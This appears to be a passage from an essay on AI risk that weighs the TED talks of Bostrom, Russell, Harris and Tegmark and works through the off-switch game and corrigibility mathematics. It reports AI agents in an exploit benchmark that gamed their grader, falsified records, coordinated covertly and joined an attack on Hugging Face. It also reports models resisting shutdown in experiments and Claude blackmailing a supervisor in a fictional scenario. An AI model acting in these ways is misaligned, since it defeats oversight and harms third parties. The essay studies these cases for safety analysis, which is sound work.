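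This reply relies on a principle Pinker stated earlier in the same essay: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He meant that a clever machine need not want power, but the principle also implies that it need not want what its makers intended.

His objection is stronger if people give the machine its goal in words. A machine asked to "make people happy" has to interpret the request, and a better interpreter will come closer to what the speaker meant. But a machine whose goal is a number, such as a count of bottles or smiles, doesn't have to interpret anything to pursue it.

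Russell wanted to use the machine's understanding. In Conn's article, he said that what we ask for is evidence of what we want, but "not ground truth". A robot built on that idea would have asked Midas whether he was sure he wanted his food, drink and relatives to turn to gold. It would then have suggested that he point at an object and say a magic word when he wanted it turned to gold.

A machine whose only goal is to help a person can still misjudge what she wants. Russell's slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, give an example in which a woman values each staple at 51 cents and each paperclip at 49, but a robot knows nothing about her preferences. She chooses two paperclips, two staples, or one of each while the robot watches. The robot then makes her 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

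If she takes two staples, she gets $1.02 worth, the most she can get at that point. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, which brings her total to $46.92. If she takes one of each, she gets only $1.00 worth, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. Taking two staples leaves her $4.08 worse off because it correctly shows the robot that she prefers staples, but not how weak that preference is.

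Pinker's point about testing is harder to answer. He wrote that engineers develop technology step by step, testing and adjusting it as they go, and that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since the early twentieth century. Pinker (2019), in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, added that Russell's own reasons for optimism looked to him like reasons why the apocalyptic fears were ill-conceived in the first place.

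The bottle factory example supports both sides. Tests on the old machinery would not have found the fault. But if the owner increased production gradually, his profit would fall from $20,000 to $17,000 when he reached 110,000 bottles, and he could notice the problem while the loss was still small. Pinker's confidence is reasonable if machines improve gradually and their early mistakes are small and visible, but much less so if they improve very quickly or can hide their mistakes.

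### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal terms of an objective in a way its author did not want. Researchers often call it reward hacking when the objective is a score used to train or grade a system. Both have occurred in systems far less capable than a superintelligence. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. The boat circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never completed the race.

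The incident of July 2026 was far more serious. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an AI agent has to break into software by using one specified weakness. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the target can't be broken into in the specified way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

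METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents had made contact by leaving messages in the cache of a shared software store. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

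Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported in a summary also called *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents needed only four hours to work out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them cheat on every task. That would have been enough, because OpenAI did not check how an agent obtained its flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected such a check, so they spent days trying to get round it. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, tamper with the grading and falsify their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command, though the cases that METR found were small and obvious tests.

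On 11 July about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and cared less about stealing the answers. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the grading worked. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. Even so, when the attack began, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours quickly took part.

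The incident counts against Pinker's second premise, because the agents understood the instructions and broke them anyway. Unlike Midas's wish, the instructions were clearly worded. They limited the agents to the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. The agents pursued a passing score instead, much as Wiener's war machine would pursue points. The incident also resembles Bostrom's mathematics example on a small scale, since Hugging Face mattered to the agents' goal only because its computers might hold useful information.

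The agents didn't behave like the simple optimiser in the argument, though, which would only maximise its own score. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases, which might explain this.

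METR saw only agents that had used the message board, so the figures don't show how common such behaviour is. It also relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR caught several of their errors and expects there are others. For harder tasks in general, an automated summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) gives a rate of cheating of at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. The summary attributes this to training that rewards results instead of honest effort, which would be a Midas problem in the reward and not in the instructions.

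The incident partly weakens Pinker's premise about testing. OpenAI was testing its models, and the test caused the harm. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so there had been warnings. But people could still interfere, so Wiener's condition for disaster did not hold. Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July, and OpenAI later shut the main model down and restricted access to it, although the agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

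### Models that learned from human writing

In 2017 Russell imagined a household robot that cooks the family cat because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. Today's language models have learned from large amounts of human writing, and any of them could explain why the robot shouldn't cook the cat. People give them vague requests every day and get roughly what they meant. A model that received Midas's wish would probably ask whether he wanted his food to turn to gold too. The version of the problem in which a machine harms people out of ignorance now looks much less likely than it did when the speakers gave their talks.

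Bostrom and Russell both expected machines to become good at understanding people, and their remedies relied on it. But a machine may or may not act on what it understands, and the Hugging Face transcripts contain examples of both. The LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes a passage from the investigation about an agent that came across the attack on Hugging Face's servers, judged it malicious and decided not to take part, though the attack still went ahead. Greenblatt also reported, somewhat reassuringly, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since their tricks were meant for the automated scorer.

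The conditions were also unusually bad. OpenAI had turned off the filters that would normally block hacking, the agents' job was to break into software, and many of them had no honest way to pass. A user who asks for a summary of a report creates none of that pressure. Models trained on human writing may follow people's intentions in most situations, but stop when their training has taught them to value a score and they cannot earn it honestly. METR could not check this, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

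## The off switch and Russell's three principles

Bostrom expected his listeners to say that if a computer started sticking electrodes into people's faces, they would just shut it off. He gave two reasons for doubting this. The first, which he illustrated with chimpanzees, was that a clever adversary plans around threats. Humans have an off switch too, he said, and pretended to choke. The second was that people may have grown dependent on the system by then, and he asked where the off switch to the internet was.

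Dependence is a familiar problem. A bank that runs everything on one computer system can't simply turn it off, even though the system doesn't resist. People can prepare by keeping backups and practising without the system. Preparation helps much less against a machine that resists, but a machine needs some reason to resist. Bostrom briefly mentioned one such reason when he said that people could stop his machine from solving its mathematical problem. Russell spent much more of his talk on it.

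### The coffee robot

Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if someone turns it off. Russell joked that it would probably also taser the other customers in Starbucks in case they interfered. He compared it to HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose mission conflicts with what the crew want. An astronaut manages to switch HAL off, but Russell warned that people might not be able to switch off a cleverer machine.

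The robot would disable its off switch even without a survival instinct. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, nothing else is worth anything, and there is a one in 100 chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.99 and disabling it is worth 1. The robot would still disable the switch if the chance were one in a million, because doing so sacrifices nothing it cares about. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that self-preservation would be a useful step towards most objectives. In *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, a podcast interview, Russell said Turing was wrong to think that people might stay in control by cutting the power, because a sufficiently intelligent machine won't let them.

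The conclusion depends heavily on the robot caring about only one thing. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a machine may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying switched on can help with one goal while damaging another. A robot that also cared about the customers would have a good reason not to taser them. Thorstad focused mainly on cases where the machine's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, which would wreck most goals that involve people. A machine would resist shutdown even then only if it cared very little about human welfare or if other goals outweighed it.

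Russell could accept all of this, since he wanted to build a machine that cares about what people want. He worried because engineers can't completely write down what people want, a lesson he drew from King Midas.

### The three principles

On Russell's slides, the three principles of his redefined AI come to this:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
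2. The machine is uncertain, to begin with, about what those preferences are.
3. The machine learns about them from human behaviour.

On stage he called the first a principle of altruism and the second a law of humility. He explained that human "values" meant whatever people would prefer their lives to be like, noble or not. The first principle conflicts with one of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Russell's robot places no value on its own existence except as a means of helping people.

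In his slides, Russell returns to the coffee example to show that a robot this unsure can still act. An instruction to fetch coffee is evidence that the person values coffee more than the robot would otherwise have guessed. The robot may know nothing about her views on the furniture, but that doesn't matter if it leaves the furniture alone. Leaving things alone is also usually a good policy, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so the existing arrangement is some evidence of what they prefer.

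Russell expected his audience to find the third principle the strangest, since people behave badly and nobody wants a robot that copies that behavior. He replied that the robot would learn from people's conduct without imitating it. If a passport official takes bribes to send his children to school, the robot should infer that he cares about their education and help him pay for it, without taking bribes itself.

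People's mistakes can mislead a robot that learns what they want from what they do. Lee Sedol played a move that lost him a game of Go. If the robot took every action as a sign of what the person wanted, it would conclude that he wanted to lose. To avoid this, it needs a model of how people think, including the limits on how far ahead they can see. Russell called such a model very complicated and didn't expect anybody to solve the problem quickly.

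*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is a best choice under two different goals, watching a person take it may not be enough for a robot to become certain which goal she has, however rational she is. Suppose a woman fills the kettle. If she wants tea, that is the only sensible thing to do. If she only wants to get warm, turning up the heating would be just as good, so she would fill the kettle half the time. A robot that began with even odds should now give tea a probability of two-thirds, and more confidence that she is rational would not raise it. She can help by choosing actions that will show the robot what she wants, as the woman with the staples and paperclips could.

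### The off-switch game

The theorem that Russell mentioned on stage without stating comes from a paper that he had written with three others at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering one action. Let *U* be how much better off the action would leave the person, compared with doing nothing. The person knows *U* and the robot doesn't, although it has some idea of the likely values. The robot has three choices:

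- It can act without asking, which disabling the off switch would allow. The person gets *U*.
- It can switch itself off. The person gets 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The person either lets it go ahead, and gets *U*, or switches it off, and gets 0.

The robot wants the person to end up as well off as possible, and it doesn't know *U*, so it compares averages. Writing E for the average over the values it thinks possible, acting is worth E[*U*] and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. The robot's gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

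Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The theorem is that this gain is never negative, and that if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, the gain is greater than zero and deferring is strictly the best choice. The gain is never negative because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of either.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring to a perfect judge has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. The robot gains 2 by keeping its off switch, even though it is 90 per cent sure that the action is good.

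The robot also has no reason to switch itself off. If the odds were even, acting would be worth −5 and switching off 0, but deferring would be worth 5, so the robot would still ask.

Russell's claim that people are "provably better off" with such a machine is correct for this game. A person without a robot gets 0, and a person whose robot defers to her can refuse anything that would give her less than 0.

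The robot defers because the person's decision carries information about whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the person with a bolt of lightning, which might also shut the robot down but strikes whether the action is good or bad. If lightning had a one in ten chance of striking while the robot waited, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, less than the 7 from acting at once. A robot with a fixed objective would likewise get no information about the action from a person reaching for the switch.

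If a careless person judges wrongly one time in five, whatever the action, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8. Acting without asking is worth 7, so the robot does better not to ask. With these odds, deferring is worse than acting without asking once she is wrong more than about 18 per cent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler model of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The person allows the action with probability

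1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 5, she wrongly refuses the good action 12 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 2 per cent of the time. Deferring to her is then worth about 7.9, so the robot still defers. With β at 10 the figure falls to about 6.3, and the robot acts on its own.

A robot with no uncertainty gains nothing by deferring. If it is sure an action is worth +10, acting gives 10, and so does deferring to a perfect judge. If the human might refuse by mistake, deferring is worse. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want can't pick out a useful action to propose. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss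 was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Anderson's two questions

After the talk, Chris Anderson asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from reading books, discovering that knowledge is better than ignorance, and rewriting its own programming. Russell answered that he wanted the robot to learn more about our objectives, and that it would become more certain only as it became more correct. He said it would also have to allow for bias in its evidence, since books mostly describe kings, princes and elite white men.

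This answered the part about learning but not the part about rewriting, which Russell could have answered with the coffee robot. A machine has a reason to protect whatever objective it has, because a future version with a different objective would stop working towards the present one. The reasoning that makes a coffee-fetching robot alarming would also make a well-designed altruistic robot stable and a badly designed one hard to correct.

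Anderson also asked about hard-wiring a robot to obey anyone who tries to switch it off. Russell rejected the idea with his example of the five-year-old in the self-driving car. He said that the more rational the person is, the more willing the robot should be to let them switch it off.

The game gives the same answer. Suppose the car is 99 per cent sure that driving on is worth +10, with a 1 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Driving on is then worth 9.7 on average. If the child presses buttons at random, deferring to her is worth less than 5, so the car should ignore her. By the same reasoning, a confident machine would defer to an adult only if the adult rarely made mistakes.

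| What the robot believes | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1 | 7 | 9 | About 18% |
| +10 with probability 0.99, −20 with probability 0.01 | 9.7 | 9.9 | About 2% |
| +10 for certain | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Most listeners will be glad that Russell's car ignores the five-year-old, but a superintelligent machine might ignore every adult for much the same reasons. The design works as long as the machine is right about how sure it should be and how reliable people are. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any pattern of human irrationality and any beliefs the robot might have, and confirms that these beliefs determine what the robot does.

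### Machines that are sure of themselves

Russell's reply to Anderson leads to a problem that writers on AI safety call fully updated deference. As a machine learns more about human preferences, it becomes more certain of them and has less reason to defer to people. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason left to let anyone switch it off. This does no harm if it has learned correctly, because it will do what people want anyway. But if it is confidently mistaken, people will want to switch it off when it no longer has a reason to let them.

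Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a partial answer in a footnote. A machine that knew a person's preferences perfectly could still lack some fact that she has, and so choose an action that she knows would be disastrous. It should therefore keep listening to her for information about the world, even when it has nothing left to learn about her preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the machine is the one with private information, it sometimes avoids shutdown even if the person it is helping is perfectly rational, because it may expect her to make the wrong decision without that information.

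The philosopher Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, attacked the theorem's assumptions using a story of Russell's about an assistant called Rob, who is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and +90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice answers accurately, she will accept nine times in ten, with an average value of 45, so asking is worth 40.5. But Alice might mishear the question, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

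40.5 − 41ε

which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Rob then books without asking. A critic might call the example contrived, but Neth noted that a similar one exists for any error rate above zero, if Rob is confident enough.

It may be reasonable for Rob to ignore an unreliable answer about a hotel. Neth was thinking of larger decisions, and borrowed another example from Russell's book, a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. If the machine is confident that people won't mind, and suspects that they don't always say what they mean, it may go ahead without asking. The idea of the game was that engineers who can't specify the right objective could rely on the machine to ask. Neth objects that they must instead give it the right starting beliefs about human preferences, which may be just as hard.

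Neth also doubted that every machine would have reason to learn. The theorem resembles I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. That proof applies to someone who maximises average value and is certain to update their beliefs by the exact rules of probability. A machine may meet neither condition. Exact updating is too hard to compute in many realistic problems, and a machine designed to be especially careful about the worst case can have reason to avoid information that might mislead it.

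Thorstad drew out a partial answer to this from Russell's approach, in which a request to shut down is itself strong evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a machine is considering an action worth +10 that has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster worth −500, and the person is right four times out of five. If she tells it to stop, the chance of disaster rises from 1 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. Carrying on is now worth about −10, so the machine stops. Fallible people can therefore still halt a machine when the possible harm is great, but only if the machine's initial estimate of the danger is high enough. If it had put the chance of disaster at one in 100,000, her request would hardly change its estimate, and it would carry on.

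Thorstad thought it usually would, unless it was badly confused about human preferences or unconcerned with them. He compared it to his dog, which prefers to eat the things it finds on walks but drops them when he tells it to. He wrote that the dog "will not eat me", though it doesn't always do what he wants.

Confusion is what worried the AI researcher Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the general model behind the off-switch game, and researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or turn it off. Carey imagined a machine that learns about human preferences correctly but has a one in ten chance of containing a programming error, a plus sign where there should be a minus. The person's true reward for one action is

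2 − 52θ

where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The alternative action always gives 1. If θ is 1, the first action costs her 50. The faulty machine calculates its reward as 2 + 52θ, which beats 1 whatever θ is, so it takes the first action no matter what it learns or what she tells it.

In 5 per cent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and these cases lower her average score by 2.5 points. Since she can never gain more than 2 points from the game, she loses on average whatever she does. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the faulty machine decides for itself whether to obey it. The theorem is about uncertainty over θ, so it doesn't cover this machine, whose mistake is about something else.

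If the engineers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the person can do much better. She recommends the safe action and tells the machine to shut down if it takes the other one. She then averages 0.9 points, scoring 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. Carey also showed that this protection can fail if the machine can avoid situations where the command applies, and that the obvious fixes were fragile. He wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system was full of mistakes.

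This is close to Anderson's hard-wired rule, which Russell had dismissed. Russell objected to a switch that any human could use, including a child. His example doesn't apply to a switch that only a few responsible operators could use, although somebody would still have to choose them. The two designs can also work together, with the machine's uncertainty handling everyday disagreements and the module kept for cases where the machine's reasoning is broken.

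Other researchers have tried to make machines indifferent to how long they run. Elliott Thornley, in *The shutdown problem* (2024), proved that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. A later group trained simple game-playing agents to have no preference between short and long runs. Thorstad objected that this indifference makes agents less useful. In a small game where an agent collects coins, such an agent chooses at random between a run of two steps and a run of five, however many more coins the longer run would bring. It doesn't resist shutdown to collect more coins, but a useful assistant sometimes ought to stay on and finish the job.

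### One robot and many people

The off-switch game has one person in it. Russell thought the hardest problem, from an AI researcher's point of view, was that there are many people, and he illustrated it with two comic conversations.

In the first, a man's digital assistant reminds him of dinner with his wife at 7:00 for their twentieth anniversary. He says he is meeting the secretary-general at 7:30. The assistant tells him not to worry, because it has arranged for the secretary-general's plane to be delayed by "some kind of computer malfunction". Russell remarked that the assistant was clearly following the wife's values. In the second, a household robot leaves its hungry owner to help people in South Sudan.

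The assistant in the first conversation ignores the trouble its plan causes a stranger, while the robot in the second weighs strangers' needs so fairly that it is no use to its owner. For example, suppose dinner is worth 5 points to the owner and the robot's help is worth 500 to somebody in South Sudan. A robot that counts everybody equally will leave to help that person. To keep it at home to cook, the designers would have to count the owner's preferences more than 100 times as heavily as the other person's. Few people would buy a robot that counts everybody equally, but one that favors its owner that heavily is hard to reconcile with Russell's statement that a robot must respect everybody's preferences.

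Russell's slides list some theory relevant to the choice. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if people share the same beliefs about the future, any policy that can't be improved for one person without hurting another amounts to maximising a weighted sum of their preferences. This supports adding preferences up but doesn't determine the weights. Russell and two colleagues studied people who disagree about the future, and found that the weights should shift towards those whose predictions turn out to be correct. The slides also mention the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that benefits so much more than other people from everything it gets that maximising a simple sum would mean giving it everything.

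The slides suggest giving no weight to preferences for other people's suffering or preferences that come from pride and envy. Most people would approve, but this is a moral decision that somebody has to build in, and observing human behaviour won't justify it. Preferences also change, and it might be easier for a machine to change them than to satisfy them. Sometimes people can't rank their options. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) points out that earlier versions of the game assumed each person values everything on a single scale, and reworks the game for people with limited reasoning and options they can't compare.

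The off-switch theorem holds because the robot and the person at the switch both care about that person's benefit. But a robot that serves everybody would expect its hungry owner to stop it from leaving for South Sudan, because he would judge the trip by its effect on him. The robot would see him as a biased judge and so have a reason not to ask him, and Russell's robot just announces that it is leaving. The more impartial a machine is, the less reason it has to obey any one person, so people would still have to agree on who may switch it off.

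### Experiments on models and shutdown

At the time of the four talks, researchers could only reason about shutdown in games and thought experiments. By 2025 they could test it on language models that use software tools. In the best-known study, which Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

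Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the problem lay in the instructions, which told the models both to finish the maths and to stop. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports their tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setting, where any delay counted as a failure. The model complied 7 per cent of the time at first, and 84 per cent when the researchers told it in advance to accept a shutdown. When they made clear that shutting down mattered more than the task, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still did so when they told it that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same wording worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. All three models obeyed every time when the order to shut down came after the maths was finished.

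These results are evidence against a drive to survive, but they fit Russell's coffee robot fairly well. His robot resists being switched off only because that would keep it from delivering the coffee, so it has no reason to resist after the delivery. The models likewise resisted shutdown when it would have interrupted a task and complied when the task was done. Unlike his robot, they stopped resisting when given one clear sentence about priorities, which a machine with a fixed objective would have treated as another obstacle.

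A commenter on the post made a related criticism, arguing that a model that works out that staying on would help with its task, and acts on it, is doing the very reasoning that people have worried about for decades. Instructions can forbid only the harmful shortcuts that somebody thinks of. One of the researchers replied that wanting to finish the current task is much narrower than a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment gave little evidence of the latter. Both accept that the model was trying to finish its work, but they disagree about how far that behavior would extend in a more capable machine.

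Google DeepMind also found signs that Gemini suspected a test. In a third of the runs where it didn't comply at once, its written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The researchers didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and the clarified wording from the earlier study worked less well in their tests than their own. They saw the results more as a warning about accidents, in which a model misreads what its user wants, than as evidence of a model pursuing its own aims.

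In a different experiment, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Ambiguous instructions explain the threat less easily than they explain the maths tests, since Claude is unlikely to have thought anyone wanted it to blackmail him. However, the situation was invented.

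Thorstad gave four reasons for not reading too much into the maths study. None of its shutdown requests concerned a catastrophe or even a serious harm. It was one study of one task. After the instruction to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. Clearer instructions removed the resistance in DeepMind's tests. The first reason matters most for the TED talks, because Bostrom and Russell were worried about a machine that resists when the stakes are high. Creating that situation would be reckless, so researchers will probably have to keep inferring how a machine would behave in it from small, artificial cases.

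*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reviews several other tests for the same tendency, including a 2023 study in which larger models expressed a stronger wish to keep their goals, and a 2026 study of models that acted to preserve another model. In its own experiment, a small model has to choose between the words "keep" and "stop" in imaginary shutdown scenarios. According to the paper, a preference for "keep" doesn't show that the model has any motive to preserve itself.

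## What the speakers asked for, and what followed

People would worry less about the off switch if they could confine a machine securely, and Bostrom considered ways to do this before he made his own proposal. Engineers could run the machine inside a simulation, but human hackers find software bugs all the time, and he doubted that a superintelligence would miss them. Engineers could also unplug the network cable, but hackers get past that barrier by fooling employees, and he was sure that someone was giving away her account details as he spoke. He also imagined that a machine might use its own circuits to send radio waves, or fake a fault to manipulate the programmers who came to inspect it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used simpler means to get in touch with one another.

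### Bostrom's case for an early start

Bostrom therefore relied on a machine that learns and shares human values, since he called writing them out in a programming language "beyond hopeless". Its makers would build it to pursue those values, or to do whatever it predicted that people would approve of. Bostrom didn't choose between these aims, though they differ. A financial adviser who wants her client's approval may hide a loss that she would report if she wanted the client to be well off.

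He was fairly optimistic because the machine would do much of the work of learning. But he said its values must match ours even in untested situations, and researchers would have to settle some esoteric questions, such as how it should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out.

Bostrom thought that making a superintelligence safe was easier than building one, but the safety work could still finish later. For example, if building the machine took 1,000 person-years and making it safe took another 300, 100 people would finish building it in ten years, while ten people working on safety would need 30. This is why he asked for as much of the safety problem as possible to be solved in advance.

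### Harris's obedient machine

Harris asked what would happen if the first superintelligent machine did exactly what its owners intended. He said it could design solar-powered machines to do any physical work for little more than the cost of raw materials, which would end drudgery and most intellectual work. He joked that people would be free to play Frisbee and give each other massages. But under the present economic and political order, he expected a few trillionaires to appear on the covers of business magazines while everyone else was "free to starve".

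Harris didn't explain the economics. If a machine does a job for $2 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work, however skilled they are. The economy produces more, but the income goes to whoever owns the machines unless governments share it out.

Harris also asked what Russia or China would do if they heard that a company in Silicon Valley was about to switch on a superintelligent machine, which could wage war with unprecedented power. The machine's obedience to its makers would make this danger worse, because a government that expects to be permanently at a rival's mercy in six months has a reason to attack now. Harris thought that even a rumour might set off a panic.

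Harris wanted his Manhattan Project to study such dangers, not to build the machine, which he thought people would build anyway. The name is awkward because the original project was a secret effort to build a weapon before Germany did, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war. A secret project on AI could start the rumours Harris feared.

Companies may race to build a superintelligence even if they all fear a disaster. Suppose two equally matched companies are building one. A careful company's machine has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a hurrying company's machine has a 10 per cent chance. A company that hurries against a careful rival finishes first nine times in ten. Finishing first without a disaster is worth 100 to a company, and a disaster is worth −100 to each. The table shows a company's average result if a rival's safe success is worth nothing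 to it, and if the two share the gains so that a rival's safe success is worth 80.

| What the company does | Winner keeps everything, rival careful | Winner keeps everything, rival hurries | Gains shared, rival careful | Gains shared, rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is careful | 48.5 | 0.8 | 88.1 | 65.6 |
| Hurries | 71.9 | 35 | 79.8 | 71 |

If the winner keeps everything, each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 35 instead of a possible 48.5. If they share the gains, a company does better by being careful, but only if it believes its rival is being careful too. Harris treated inequality and the arms race as separate problems. In this example, sharing the wealth removes much of the reason to race, but the companies also need some way to check on each other.

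### Tegmark's rocket and the Asilomar principles

Tegmark got the rocket metaphor from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Tallinn argued that a powerful rocket is no use unless people can steer it and know where they want to go. For Tegmark, steering meant winning what he called the "wisdom race" between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it.

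He held up the Apollo 11 mission as a model of planning ahead, but NASA had learned from mistakes too. After a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew several missions, with and without crews, before it attempted a landing. Apollo is a good example of careful engineering, but it doesn't show that engineers can get something right the first time by planning alone.

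Tegmark offered the Asilomar principles for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), 146 people attended the Asilomar conference in January 2017, including Russell, Bostrom, Elon Musk and the Google co-founder Larry Page. The institute drafted a list of principles, which the participants debated and edited. More than 1,200 AI researchers later signed the final list of 23.

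Tegmark gave a reason for each of the three he presented. He wanted to stop an arms race in autonomous weapons, and pointed out that biologists and chemists had pushed successfully for bans on biological and chemical weapons and that people now associate those sciences mainly with cures. On inequality, he said that if AI makes the economy much larger and people still can't divide the gains so that everyone is better off, "then shame on us". On safety research, he asked who in the audience had ever had a computer crash, and said that people were about to put equally faulty and hackable machines in charge of far more.

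He left out the principle closest to Harris's worry. It says that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards" (Kumar, 2017, *August, 2017 Newsletter*). The annual report says the principles have "real teeth" because they mention superintelligence and existential risk by name. Naming them took some courage in 2017, but a company that signed and then cut corners faced no penalty.

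### Tegmark's possible futures

Tegmark had many options for the rocket's destination. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised 12 from Tegmark's book. In one, property rights keep the peace between humans and superintelligences. In another, an AI runs society under strict rules and most people approve.

In his talk, Tegmark compared only a few possible futures. One was an "enslaved god," a superintelligent AI that would work without an internet connection. Bostrom had told his audience not to trust that kind of confinement. Tegmark added that enslaving a superior mind might be wrong in itself, and he quoted Lord Acton's warning that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Another future was letting machines replace people. He warned that these heirs might be unconscious "zombies" that fooled people into seeing them as their children, and he said that people who didn't want to go extinct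 deserved a say.

Keeping today's technology forever was no better, he said, because an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe out humanity. This is a weak reason to hurry, because the last asteroid to cause a mass extinction struck 66 million years ago, and people could spend a few centuries on safety with very little extra risk from asteroids.

In the Amara transcript, he says that friendly AI could build every kind of society, from pious to hedonistic, and let people choose where to live. But someone would have to decide whether a strict society may stop its children from leaving, and if people couldn't agree, the machine would decide. A friendly AI with that much power looks a lot like the AI ruler in his book, and people couldn't take the power back if its values turned out to be slightly wrong.

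### The poll

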